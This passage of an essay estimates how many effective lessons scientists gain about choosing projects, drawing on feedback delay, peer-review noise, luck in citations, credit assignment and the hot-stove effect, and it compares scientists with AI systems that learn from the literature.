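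The files show that operators often took the same image again with different settings in sessions that seemed to be run by hand. These retries made up 19% of the measurements but took 32% of the measuring time. After a third of the retries, the operator moved to another spot, which Kalinin and colleagues interpret as giving up on the image. Each retry shows that someone judged an image inadequate, but the files do not record what was wrong with it. They also omit operations that failed before anyone saved a file, and about 80% of the records do not identify the material.

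Kalinin and colleagues want future instruments to log failed and unsaved operations too, and to link the log to a history of the sample and a record of decisions. For an AI controller, the decision record would include the goal, the evidence, the options, the choice and the outcome. People would explain only consequential decisions, such as stopping an experiment.

Air Street Press warns that a model given such logs "will learn noise with confidence" if they record that an experiment failed but not whether the idea was wrong, the reagent had gone off or the test was too weak to detect an effect. Even published failures often lack this kind of information. A review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals found that only 30% discussed whether the study was large enough to detect an effect, and only half clearly defined their main outcome.

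Suppose a chemist gives an idea a 50% chance of being right. An experiment with good reagents works 95% of the time if the idea is right and never works if it is wrong. Half of reagent batches are bad, and nothing works with those. If the log entry for an experiment is only "failed", the chance that the idea is right drops from 50% to 34%. If the entry also records that another reaction with the same batch worked, the chance drops to 5%. If it records that the batch was bad, the chance stays at 50%.

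A scientist can therefore still learn something from an unexplained failure, and could learn a lot from many of them if their causes were unrelated to the quality of the idea. This may be why random measurement error did so little harm in the Glorius group's test. Unexplained failures are more misleading when they share a cause. If a log of every early attempt to copy the TEA laser left out the length of the wires, it would suggest that TEA lasers do not work.

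People can add the missing explanations, but they may tidy them if they expect someone to judge the record. Air Street Press warns that an electronic notebook can turn into a compliance exercise, with scientists filling in neat reasons afterwards. It recommends dating each entry before the result is known, preserving disagreements, and keeping the task short, because ten honest minutes on a decision are more useful than an hour spent making it look good. Automatic logs are harder to tidy but lack reasons, so a useful record probably needs both the logs and reasons written before the result is known.

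Air Street Press also proposes a test of whether such records teach taste. One model would learn from papers alone and another from papers and decision histories, and both would rank the next experiments on unfamiliar projects. If the histories helped only in the laboratory that produced them, they would be little more than a useful record of local habits.

### Who loses more

Gaps in the written record hurt a system that learns only from papers more than a scientist with good colleagues when both judge projects in that scientist's specialty. The typical scientist sees 40 outcomes of their own, about half of which never reach print, and also hears about failures from labmates and friends. The method that works 20% of the time succeeds in 67% of papers, so a system that took the papers at face value would overestimate its success rate by 47 percentage points, however many it read. A chemist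 who heard the results of all ten colleagues who tried the method would usually come within about 13 points of the true rate.

A system could reduce this error by estimating how strongly each field filters its results, for example by comparing registered reports with ordinary papers. It would still lack most of the tacit knowledge that passes between laboratories through visits and conversation.

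But colleagues can help only with the projects they know about. A medical researcher in Springer Nature's survey lost more than two years to a widely used method that did not measure what it was supposed to, and to antibodies that were nearly useless. The warnings appeared years later, in brief remarks in two articles. Ritu Dhand, the publisher's chief scientific officer, argues that researchers once knew more of the people in their fields and could pass on null results in person, which is harder now that research is about three times larger and spread across more countries. Springer Nature has a financial interest in this argument because it sells publication, but personal contacts plausibly reach a shrinking share of any field.

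Outside their own specialty, scientists depend on papers almost as much as the system does, but they read far fewer. A chemist who moves into a new field leaves behind most of the people who would have told them what had already failed. A system that has read the whole literature has at least learned from the published failures, and it could learn from many unpublished ones if laboratories shared their notebooks, as Norquist's did.

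## Delay, luck and credit assignment

Scientists learn less than the number of outcomes they see would suggest. The outcome of a project may become clear after the scientist has chosen the next ten, and it may depend more on luck than on the choice of project.

### Feedback delay

Feedback delay is the time between a research decision and a usable signal of whether it was good. The delay may be minutes for a plot, but it is often years for the choice of problem, because the scientist has to finish the work, publish it and wait for others to react.

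In machine learning, testing an idea often takes months, as Chris Olah notes in *Research Taste Exercises*. Review then adds a few more. Researchers who submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference on 28 May 2021 heard the decisions on 28 September, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). It takes years to find out whether a paper mattered. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) waited seven years to count citations to papers from the 2014 conference.

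Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, examined 27,016 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. On average, the first paper came out 15.2 months after the start of a biomedical project and 22.4 months after the start of a behavioural or social science project. These averages probably understate the time to a project's main result, because researchers can link any paper to a grant. Riley and colleagues removed nearly 16,000 papers that came out before their projects began.

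Finding out whether a medical idea works takes far longer. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* compiles studies of such delays. One study started from highly cited papers and found that the same treatment had first been described a median of 24 years earlier. Another estimated 17 years from original research to use in practice. Both estimates start from ideas that succeeded, so they don't measure how long a field takes to give up on a bad one.

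Economists wait unusually long for publication. According to Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, papers in five leading economics journals took more than two years on average from submission to acceptance, compared with six months at the general science journals *Nature* and *PNAS*. The slowest paper took seven years and five months. Much of the delay in the slowest cases came from authors, who kept the paper for 26 months between rounds. Hadavand and colleagues then allowed eight or nine years for citations to accumulate.

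| Field | Choice of project to first result | Choice to publication | Choice to settled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Several months | About a year | About 8 years |
| Biomedicine | About 9 months | 15 months | About 20 years |
| Economics | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 4 years | About 12 years |

The table combines these figures with the assumptions that biomedical journals take six months and that an economics project needs a year or two to produce a result. Nobody has measured when a field settles its opinion, so the last column uses the time researchers waited before counting citations or, for biomedicine, the time a treatment took to become established.

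If a scientist starts *r* projects a year and each verdict takes *d* years, they have *r*(*t* − *d*) usable outcomes after *t* years. With two projects a year and a five-year delay, that is 10 outcomes at year 10 and 50 at year 30, compared with 20 and 60 without the delay. Five years is a compromise that, in most fields, allows time for publication and the first reactions but not for a settled verdict.

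At any stage, the delay leaves this scientist with ten fewer outcomes to learn from, which is half the total at year 10 but only a sixth at year 30. Someone who tends to choose overambitious projects would choose ten of them before learning how the first turned out. Averaged over the thirty years, the scientist has about 21 earlier outcomes to draw on when choosing a project, instead of 30.

Real careers start more slowly, which makes the early shortage worse. The typical scientist has completed about ten projects by their 14th year of publishing. If each verdict comes five years after publication, they have received only about five by then.

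A short delay between an experiment and its result barely reduces the number of outcomes a scientist can learn from. A chemist who runs four experiments a week and waits a week for each result is four outcomes behind, out of about 6,000 in thirty years. This is one reason scientists can become very good at experiments while remaining unsure which problems to work on.

A scientist can learn from signals that arrive before the settled verdict, such as whether the catalyst worked, what the referees thought and whether anyone asked about the work at a conference. These earlier signals are less reliable.

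### Label noise

Label noise is error in the signal that marks a project as a success or a failure. For many researchers, the most prominent early signal is whether a journal or conference accepts the paper. The NeurIPS organisers have twice measured how much acceptance depends on which reviewers a paper gets.

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

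The two committees agreed less on honours than on acceptance. In 2021 one recommended 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Such an honour is therefore very weak evidence of a researcher's good taste.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores for 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference to estimate how often two committees would disagree on the same paper. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 ranged from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend, although the conference has grown enormously since 2014. They may be slightly low, because the method also understated the disagreement that Beygelzimer and colleagues had measured directly.

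Authors are no better at judging their own work. Before the 2021 decisions, they gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better around a third of the time.

#### How much noise costs

Suppose bold projects succeed 60% of the time and cautious ones 40%, but a quarter of the successes and a quarter of the failures are mislabeled. Bold projects then appear to succeed 55% of the time, because 45% are correctly labeled successes and 10% are mislabeled failures. Cautious projects appear to succeed 45% of the time, so the mislabeling halves the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

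In general, if a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. The number of outcomes someone needs to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so each outcome is worth about (1 − 2*e*)² of a clean one:

| Share of labels that are wrong (*e*) | Value of one outcome | What 100 outcomes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
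| 0.4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A typical scientist sees 40 outcomes in a career. Telling bold projects from cautious ones with reasonable confidence takes about 100 correctly labeled outcomes, or 400 if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

This discount applies to weak effects like the one in the example. Noise removes a larger share of the information when the effect is strong. An error-free outcome that settles a question with even odds gives one bit of information, but if the label has a 25% chance of being wrong, it gives only 0.19 bits. The formula also holds only if errors are random. If people in a field tend to call fashionable projects successes, a scientist who sees more outcomes will only become more confident that fashionable projects are good.

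The NeurIPS experiments allow a rough estimate of how much an author learns from one accept-or-reject decision. Let *d* be the share of papers on which two committees disagree and *d*₀ the share on which they would disagree by chance. One committee's decision is then worth about 1 − *d*/*d*₀ of an error-free decision. When successes and failures are equally common, this equals (1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the probability that a decision is wrong. The result is 0.31 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, so an author learns about a third as much from an acceptance or rejection as from an error-free decision.

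Even a clean verdict of this kind would only show what committees tend to think. Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how strict each reviewer was, came from opinions the other reviewers did not share. Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). This may be partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores can weaken the correlation. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores did tend to get more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

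### Luck in a paper's impact

Citations are a slower signal than acceptance, and they seem to be noisy too. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years (*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, 2016). They found that each physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. They call this the random-impact rule.

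They explain the pattern with a model in which a paper's impact, measured by citations after ten years, is the product of two numbers. The first, *Q*, belongs to the scientist and stays constant throughout the career. The second, *p*, is the potential of the particular project, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. On a logarithmic scale the two add up, so their variances can be compared. The variance was 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in impact between papers.

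*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 14 scientific fields and estimated a much lower share for luck than the earlier study did, from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy. The physicists in the earlier study may have been more alike, since all of them had survived twenty years of competition for jobs. Luck accounts for a larger share of the variation when people differ less.

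By either estimate, it is hard for scientists to judge themselves by their citations, and a single paper that does well is weak evidence. With the physicists' figures, a scientist needs about five papers before the average reflects the scientist more than luck. With the later figures, about two are enough.

The model counts everything that varies from one of a scientist's papers to the next as luck, which it calls *p*. If a physicist chose one problem well and the next one badly, the difference would go into *p*. Sinatra and colleagues point out that *Q* could reflect a scientist's education or institution as well as ability, without any change to the mathematics.

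Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested the model on open-source software developers, measuring a package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. The timing of a person's biggest hit was again close to random. But a stable personal factor explained only about a fifth of the tendency for successful people to stay successful. The rest behaved like momentum, where one success boosts the next few and then the effect fades. If science works the same way, a chemist with three well-cited papers in a row may credit their own judgment even though the second and third owed much to the attention the first received.

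The random-impact rule is also hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists learn a lot from their outcomes, because learning should make their later papers do better. Sinatra and colleagues compared *Q* in the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. In 95% of them, the change was no larger than shuffling the papers would produce. Scientists may still improve without it showing, since their competitors improve too and citations are too noisy to reveal small gains. But any gains over their competitors cannot be large compared with the noise.

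### Credit assignment

Even when a project is correctly labeled a failure, the scientist has to work out which of its hundreds of decisions caused the failure. This problem is called credit assignment.

For example, suppose the chemist's new catalyst produces nothing after six months' work and, for simplicity, that exactly one of five plausible causes is to blame. The chemist thinks there is a 30% chance that the idea itself is wrong. Each of the other four causes has a check that could rule it out.

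| Possible cause | Chance at the start | Check | Chance that the idea was wrong, if the check rules out this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea was wrong | 30% | None | |
| An ingredient was impure | 25% | Repeat with a fresh batch | 40% |
| The student made mistakes | 20% | Ask an experienced chemist to repeat it | 55% |
| The test could not detect a small yield | 15% | Try the test on a catalyst known to work | 75% |
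| The student stopped the reaction too early | 10% | Run it for longer | 100% |

The last column assumes that the chemist does the checks in order and that each one finds nothing. A chemist who skips them all and concludes that the idea was bad has a 70% chance of being wrong. Four checks can take weeks, and a chemist with a grant report to write may not have time for them. Laboratory records may not help, since many don't include the reason an experiment failed.

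The experienced chemist could judge the idea with less work by repeating the reaction once, with a fresh ingredient, a better test and more time. If it fails again, the idea was wrong. If it works, the idea was right and one of the other four causes explains the first failure. The chemist won't know which one, but that matters less for choosing the next project.

With these odds, it would be sensible to blame the method first, as the molecular biologists in Fugelsang and colleagues' study usually did. But a scientist who always blames the method may never find out that an idea was bad.

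Sometimes a failure of method is hard to separate from a bad choice of project. If a reaction takes ten years of practice and the laboratory has only a first-year student, the student made the mistakes, but the chemist chose a project that the laboratory could not do. A rival with better equipment could be right to choose the same project. So a project's failure can be a reason for one laboratory to avoid a problem without being a reason for others to avoid it.

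### The hot-stove effect

Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck, because people stop trying things that went badly. Mark Twain described a cat that, after sitting on a hot stove lid, never sits on one again, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot-stove effect after this in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They offered it as an alternative to the usual explanation for why people and organisations avoid risk, which is that they are cautious by nature.

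Suppose 100 chemists try a new method that works 60% of the time, while the old method works 50% of the time. Each chemist keeps using the new method until it has failed more often than it has worked, then permanently returns to the old one. On the first try, 40 fail and give up. Others succeed once, fail twice and give up too. Eventually about 67 of the 100 abandon the better method, though each one's own record seems to justify the decision.

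Continued use corrects the opposite mistake. If the new method works only 40% of the time, 40 chemists still succeed on the first try and think well of it, but they keep using it, see it fail, and eventually all give it up. Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the argument to people who merely use a disappointing option less often, since they still collect less evidence about it than about the options they like.

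More years of experience don't remove this bias, because the chemists who gave up get no new evidence about the method. The 33 who kept using it can tell them how it went, so other people's results are especially valuable for methods a scientist has abandoned. A scientist can also retry an abandoned method when doing so takes little time or money.

Noisy outcomes make the problem worse. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. A student who abandons a line of work after one rejection will sometimes give up a good one, and Beygelzimer and colleagues advise authors not to be too discouraged by rejection. Delay may help a little, because a scientist who waits five years for a first outcome will often have started a second project on the same idea by then, and so will have a second outcome before deciding whether to drop it.

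### When to trust a scientist's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying expert intuition, with Kahneman showing that it is often wrong and Klein that it is often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right and found that they mostly agreed.

Skilled intuition, in their account, is recognition. An experienced nurse senses that a baby is ill because something about the baby matches earlier cases, even if the nurse cannot say what. This requires an environment where visible cues have a stable relationship with what happens next, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses and fire commanders have both, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead do not, because their environment is close to unpredictable.

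Some patterns hold on average but not every time. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but good play wins more often over time, and they see enough hands to learn what good play is. A scientist choosing projects is like a poker player who plays only 40 hands in a career, learns the result of each one several years later and doesn't always find out which cards mattered.

Kahneman and Klein mention a review that found expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and others. They also argue that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that people find it hard to tell where their own skill ends. A physicist, for example, may be expert at calculations and ordinary at choosing problems.

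The table applies their two conditions to research decisions. The ratings are judgments, based on the delays and noise described above.

| Decision | Are the patterns regular? | Feedback | How far to trust an experienced scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a plot or finding a fault in code | Yes | Minutes or hours, usually clear | A long way |
| Designing an experiment with a familiar method | Yes | Days or weeks, fairly clear | A long way |
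| Guessing whether a surprising result will recur | Mostly | Weeks, if someone repeats it | Fairly far |
| Judging a manuscript | Partly | Months, and referees often disagree | For serious flaws, but not for ranking good papers |
| Choosing a project that will work | Partly | A year or more, with many possible causes of failure | Somewhat, in a familiar area |
| Choosing a problem that will matter | Weakly | Many years, with a lot of luck | Not far |

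A scientist's confidence is a poor guide to where their judgment falls on this table. Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot reliably tell their sound intuitions from their unsound ones, and that those who succeed by chance tend to think they are skilled. With thousands of scientists choosing projects, some will have long runs of success by luck.

Feedback can also mislead people in a consistent direction. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands, and so infected them. Similarly, a senior scientist's support can bring a favourite problem money, good students and attention, so that it produces well-cited papers whether or not it was the best choice.

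Statistical methods often do better than people where patterns are weak, because they pick up faint cues and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared mechanical predictions with human ones. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in only eight. But such methods need a reliable measure of success, many similar cases and conditions that do not change much. All three can be available for predicting whether a reaction will work, but they are hard to get for predicting which problem will matter in twenty years, because citations are a noisy measure, important problems are often unlike earlier ones, and the field may have changed by the time the outcome is known.

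## Combining the sources into one effective number

A typical scientist sees the outcomes of about 40 of their own projects in thirty years, hears about some 170 projects from other people and opens more than 5,000 papers. The sum of these figures would mean little, because half an hour with a paper teaches less about choosing projects than a year spent on one. The effective number of outcomes puts all this experience on one scale. It is the number of independent, clearly observed outcomes of the scientist's own projects that would teach as much as everything the scientist has seen. Estimating it takes four steps:

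1. Multiply the number of outcomes from each source by a weight, which is how much one of them teaches compared with an outcome of the scientist's own, and add the results.
2. Divide by a clustering factor, because outcomes that share a method or a mistake teach less than the same number of separate ones.
3. Reduce the value of old outcomes, because the field has moved on.
4. Reduce what remains to allow for projects that look like successes but were not, and the reverse.

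### Adding up the weighted outcomes

The table shows the first step for two scientists. The typical scientist has the middle counts and weights from the earlier estimates. The busy scientist reads about 250 articles a year, a more generous count that includes every article opened, even those with no result the reader could have predicted.

| Source | Typical scientist | Own-outcome equivalents | Busy scientist | Own-outcome equivalents |
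|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own projects | 40 × 1 | 40 | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| Other people's projects, followed closely | 52 × 0.3 | 15.6 | 200 × 0.3 | 60 |
| Projects heard about in outline | 120 × 0.1 | 12 | Not counted | 0 |
| Papers refereed | 25 × 0.1 | 2.5 | 150 × 0.1 | 15 |
| Papers read | 410 × 0.03 | 12.3 | 7,500 × 0.01 to 0.05 | 75 to 375 |
| **Total** | | **82** | | **210 to 510** |

The weights are assumptions, and most come from the rough comparison with surgeons and shipyards. The 0.1 for refereeing is a new guess, set higher than the weight for reading because a referee has to commit to a judgment.

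Two sources support giving reading a low weight. Oliver Sourbut, in *You can't skip exploration*, writes that people usually learn more from trying research than from reading or talking about it, because a description carries much less information than the experience. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) attributes a senior scientist's judgment to years of absorbing failed attempts, which people share through mentoring and conversation but rarely in papers. Neither source quantifies the difference.

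The next table shows the typical scientist's effective number as each weight in turn moves from its low value to its high value, with everything else held fixed.

| Weight changed | Range of the weight | Total for the typical scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Papers read | 0.01 to 0.1 | 74 to 111 |
| Projects heard about in outline | 0.02 to 0.3 | 73 to 106 |
| Projects followed closely | 0.1 to 0.6 | 72 to 98 |
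| Papers refereed | 0.03 to 0.3 | 81 to 87 |

The weight on reading affects the total most, though only by a small margin. It matters far more for the busy scientist. At 0.01 per article, reading contributes more than the scientist's own 60 projects, and at 0.05 it makes up almost three-quarters of the total. Someone who thinks reading trains taste will therefore get a much larger number than someone who thinks it mainly supplies facts. A trial could settle part of this disagreement by giving some doctoral students an extra project and others an extra year's worth of reading, then testing how well each group predicts new results.

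Increasing the number of the scientist's own projects from 8 to 150, its full range, raises the total from 50 to 192, a larger change than any weight produces. The total is about 13 with every count and weight at its lowest and about 540 with every one at its highest.

### Outcomes that stand or fall together

Suppose the chemist has run twenty projects on one family of catalysts. If the family has a hidden weakness, or the laboratory's main instrument reads too high, many of the twenty will mislead the chemist in the same way. The clustering factor is

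1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of outcomes in a related group and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. When *r* is 0, the outcomes are independent and the factor is 1. When *r* is 1, every outcome repeats the first and the factor is *m*.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *m* independent measurements has 1/*m* of the variance of a single one. If the measurements are correlated, this variance is multiplied by the clustering factor, so *m* outcomes are worth *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Survey statisticians call the factor the design effect, a term Leslie Kish coined in 1965. Medical researchers need it because patients at the same clinic tend to be similar. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, for example, gives correlations for 39 characteristics so that others can work out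 how many extra patients a study needs.

With *r* at 0.2, the chemist's twenty projects have a factor of 4.8 and are worth about 4.2 independent ones. A hundred projects on the same family would be worth 4.8, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/*r*, which is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low" for sources whose errors are related. Someone trying to learn which projects work therefore gains much more from a first project on something unrelated, which adds a whole outcome, than from a twenty-first on the same family, which adds only 0.03.

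If all of a scientist's experience falls into groups of twenty outcomes with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the typical scientist's total shrinks from 82 to 17 effective outcomes, and the busy scientist's from 210–510 to 44–106. The typical scientist then has fewer effective outcomes than projects of their own, because those projects are also correlated.

Nobody has measured how strongly research outcomes are correlated, so both numbers are guesses. The table shows how the typical scientist's 82 changes under other guesses.

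| Outcomes in each group | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 46 | 32 |
| 20 | 42 | 17 | 10 |
| 50 | 24 | 8 | 4 |

Using the same correlation for every source is also a simplification. A story about a colleague's project has its own errors, such as those introduced by the colleague's excuses, which make it less correlated with the other outcomes in its group. Papers may be more correlated with each other than projects are, because publication bias pushes them all in the same direction.

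### How old outcomes fade

Sourbut calls research taste a kind of capital that loses value over time, partly because fields change and partly because people age, get distracted or otherwise become less sharp. He thinks the loss is slow in stable fields and can be very fast in AI.

Suppose a scientist gains *g* outcomes a year and each one loses a fraction *δ* of its value every year. After *t* years, the stock of experience is worth

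(*g*/*δ*) × (1 − (1 − *δ*)^*t*)

which never exceeds *g*/*δ*. With two projects a year and a 10% loss, the stock is worth 13 fresh outcomes after ten years and 19 after thirty, and it would never reach more than 20 however long the scientist worked. A veteran of thirty years has seen three times as many outcomes as a colleague with ten years' experience, but has less than one and a half times the stock.

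The 10% is a guess. *ANML* (2026), a proposal for crediting contributions to machine learning, assumes a similar rate for fast-moving machine-learning research and much lower ones for mathematics and established science. The table applies its rates to a scientist with two projects a year.

| Field | Assumed loss each year | Worth after 10 years | Worth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory | 0.1% | 19.9 | 59.1 |
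| Established science | 1% | 19.1 | 52.1 |
| Fast-moving machine learning | 10% | 13.0 | 19.2 |

These rates describe how long a contribution stays relevant, but taste may go out of date faster. A theorem proved in 1990 is still true, but a mathematician's sense in 1990 of which problems were ready to be solved may be of little use now.

Slow feedback makes the loss worse. If a project's outcome takes five years to arrive and loses 10% of its value each year as the field moves on, it has lost 41% of its value before the scientist learns from it. The ceiling for two projects a year then falls from 20 to about 12.

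Experience may also lose value when a scientist moves to another subject, though the evidence is indirect. Established researchers who change field tend to do less well afterwards, and lost expertise is one suspected reason. But *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of this penalty, so part of it probably reflects doubts among the people choosing applicants. Those who changed field and enrolled were still less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

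### The estimate after all four steps

Fading and clustering interact. If a scientist's related projects come close together, for example within three years on one topic, they fade together and the two reductions multiply. If they are spread over a whole career, most of the early ones have faded by the end, so fewer remain to repeat each other and the clustering factor is smaller. The table gives the two results as a range. The last row assumes that one project in ten is labeled wrongly, which reduces each outcome to 0.64 of a clear one.

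| | Typical scientist | Busy scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 82 | 210 to 510 |
| With groups of 20 and *r* = 0.2 | 17 | 44 to 106 |
| With 10% fading a year as well | 5 to 13 | 14 to 78 |
| With one label in ten wrong as well | 4 to 8 | 9 to 50 |

On these assumptions, after thirty years of research a typical scientist has the equivalent of fewer than ten clean, independent and current lessons about which projects to choose. That number is probably too low for a steady field, where outcomes keep their value. It is also based on outcomes arriving evenly, but most scientists see more of them late in their careers. Someone with ten projects in the first 14 years and thirty in the next 16 would keep the equivalent of 16 of the 40, compared with 13 if they were spread evenly.

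The range from 4 to 50 is wide, but it has a limited effect on the data-volume argument. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, moving from one end of the range to the other changes an AI's predicted lead by 1.1*b*, about what the AI would gain from ten times as much data.

### How many past attempts people use

*Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimates from data how many of their own past attempts people draw on, using a model of how people try again after failing. In the model, an attempt has many parts, each with a score between 0 and 1. The parts of a grant application, for example, include a budget, preliminary data and a data management plan.

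When applicants try again, they go through the parts one at a time. For each part, they either write a new version, which takes time and gets a random score, or reuse the best version from their last *k* attempts. If the best version has score *x*, the chance that they write a new one is (1 − *x*)^*α*, so they are less likely to replace a good part than a bad one. A larger *α* makes them reuse more.

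If *k* is 0, every application starts from nothing and the applicant never improves. If *k* has no limit, quality keeps rising and each new application takes less time than the last. Between these extremes, the model has a sharp threshold at *k** = 1/*α*. Applicants below it improve slightly at first and then stagnate, while those above it keep improving. Once *k* reaches *k** + 1, remembering more attempts does not make them improve any faster.

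The threshold depends on how long a good version survives. If *α* is 0.6 and one part of an application scores 0.99, the applicant still rewrites that part about 6% of the time. Someone who remembers only the last attempt loses the good version at the first rewrite, after about 16 attempts. Someone who remembers two attempts loses it only after two rewrites in a row, which takes about 250 attempts. Someone who remembers three would take about 4,000 attempts to lose it, but would probably find a better version first, since that takes about 1,600. Here *k** is 1.67, so an applicant who remembers one attempt stagnates, one who remembers two improves, and one who remembers three does as well as someone who remembers everything.

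Yin and colleagues compared the model with three sets of records: 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-up companies, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. They counted a start-up as successful if it went public or sold for a high price, and an attack as successful if it killed someone. In all three, those who eventually succeeded took less and less time between failures, while those who never succeeded did not speed up. Among the successful grant applicants, the tenth gap between failures was about 44% as long as the first.

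Eventual winners and losers made about equally good first attempts, but only the winners had improved by their second. Both groups had failed about the same number of times before their last attempt, so the number of failures did not distinguish applicants who learned from those who did not. The timing of an applicant's first three failures, however, was enough to rank a future winner above a future loser about 70% of the time.

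To estimate *k*, the researchers extracted medical subject terms from the abstracts of grant applications submitted after 2008. They counted the terms in each application that had not appeared in the applicant's previous *k* applications. If applicants draw on their last *k* attempts, the number of new terms should fall at the same rate as the time between attempts. The two rates differed when *k* was three or less, and were statistically indistinguishable for every larger value. So successful applicants seemed to use at least four past attempts, but the data could not show whether they used four or all of them. The researchers had too little data to run the same test on unsuccessful applicants.

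This minimum is compatible with the estimates of fading. Losing 10% each year gives the same ceiling as remembering the last ten years perfectly and nothing earlier. At two projects a year, that ceiling is 20 outcomes. Yin and colleagues do not model fading separately, or learning from other people, but they suggest that *k* can stand in for several kinds of forgetting. For instance, an application from four failures ago may be useless because someone has since disproved the idea or published it first.

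The model's result that three or four attempts are enough probably does not apply to real research. If it did, the amount of experience a scientist has would matter much less than the data-volume argument requires. The model's applicants know the score of each part and can reuse a good budget unchanged. A chemist whose project fails often cannot tell which part was bad, and cannot reuse last year's choice of problem once that problem has been solved.

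### Learning rules instead of success rates

One objection to the effective number is that scientists look for causes as well as counting successes and failures, and one well-understood failure can settle many later decisions.

Suppose the chemist has tested twenty catalysts, and eight worked. From the success rate alone, the chemist would give the next catalyst a 40% chance of working. But if the chemist notices that all eight successes contain nickel and none of the failures do, the same twenty outcomes support a confident prediction about every new catalyst.

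People also differ in how they use the same kind of evidence. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), 100 children had five minutes to open five boxes with keys. The 34 who ran out of time generally made more attempts than the 66 who opened every box. This is partly because finishing ended the task, but the children with the most outcomes were still often those who had learned least from them. Children also tried the same key in the same box twice in a row more often than chance would predict, as if to check whether the first failure was a fluke. A simple count would treat the second try as a new outcome.

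The number of outcomes limits which rules scientists can trust, even though the objection is right about how they learn. Suppose the chemist had tested only five catalysts and two had worked. An irrelevant feature present in two of the five would have a one in ten chance of matching the successes exactly, so a chemist who considered ten such features should expect one false rule. With twenty catalysts and eight successes, the chance of an exact match for an irrelevant feature present in eight of them would be about one in 126,000.

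If the twenty catalysts came from five batches, and the catalysts in each batch all worked or all failed, they would test a feature shared by the whole batch no better than five catalysts would. The effective number is therefore a rough guide both to how complicated a rule a scientist can safely learn and to how well they know a success rate.

### What people know before the first outcome

The effective number also leaves out what someone knew before they saw any outcomes. Statisticians sometimes express such knowledge as a number of imaginary outcomes. Suppose a method really works 20% of the time, and two chemists each start with a belief equivalent to ten imaginary outcomes. One expects the method to work 50% of the time and the other expects 25%. After ten real projects, of which two succeed, the first chemist's estimate is 35% and the second's is 22.5%. The first chemist would need about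 110 real projects to reach 22.5%.

Good training can therefore be worth more than a whole career of one's own projects. Sourbut thinks some of what training teaches, such as open-mindedness and planning for informative surprises, carries over between fields, while a feel for which experiments are worth doing comes mostly from experience in the field itself. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, an essay about how AI systems learn, similarly describes any agent as bringing learned intuitions to a task and improving them by exploring.

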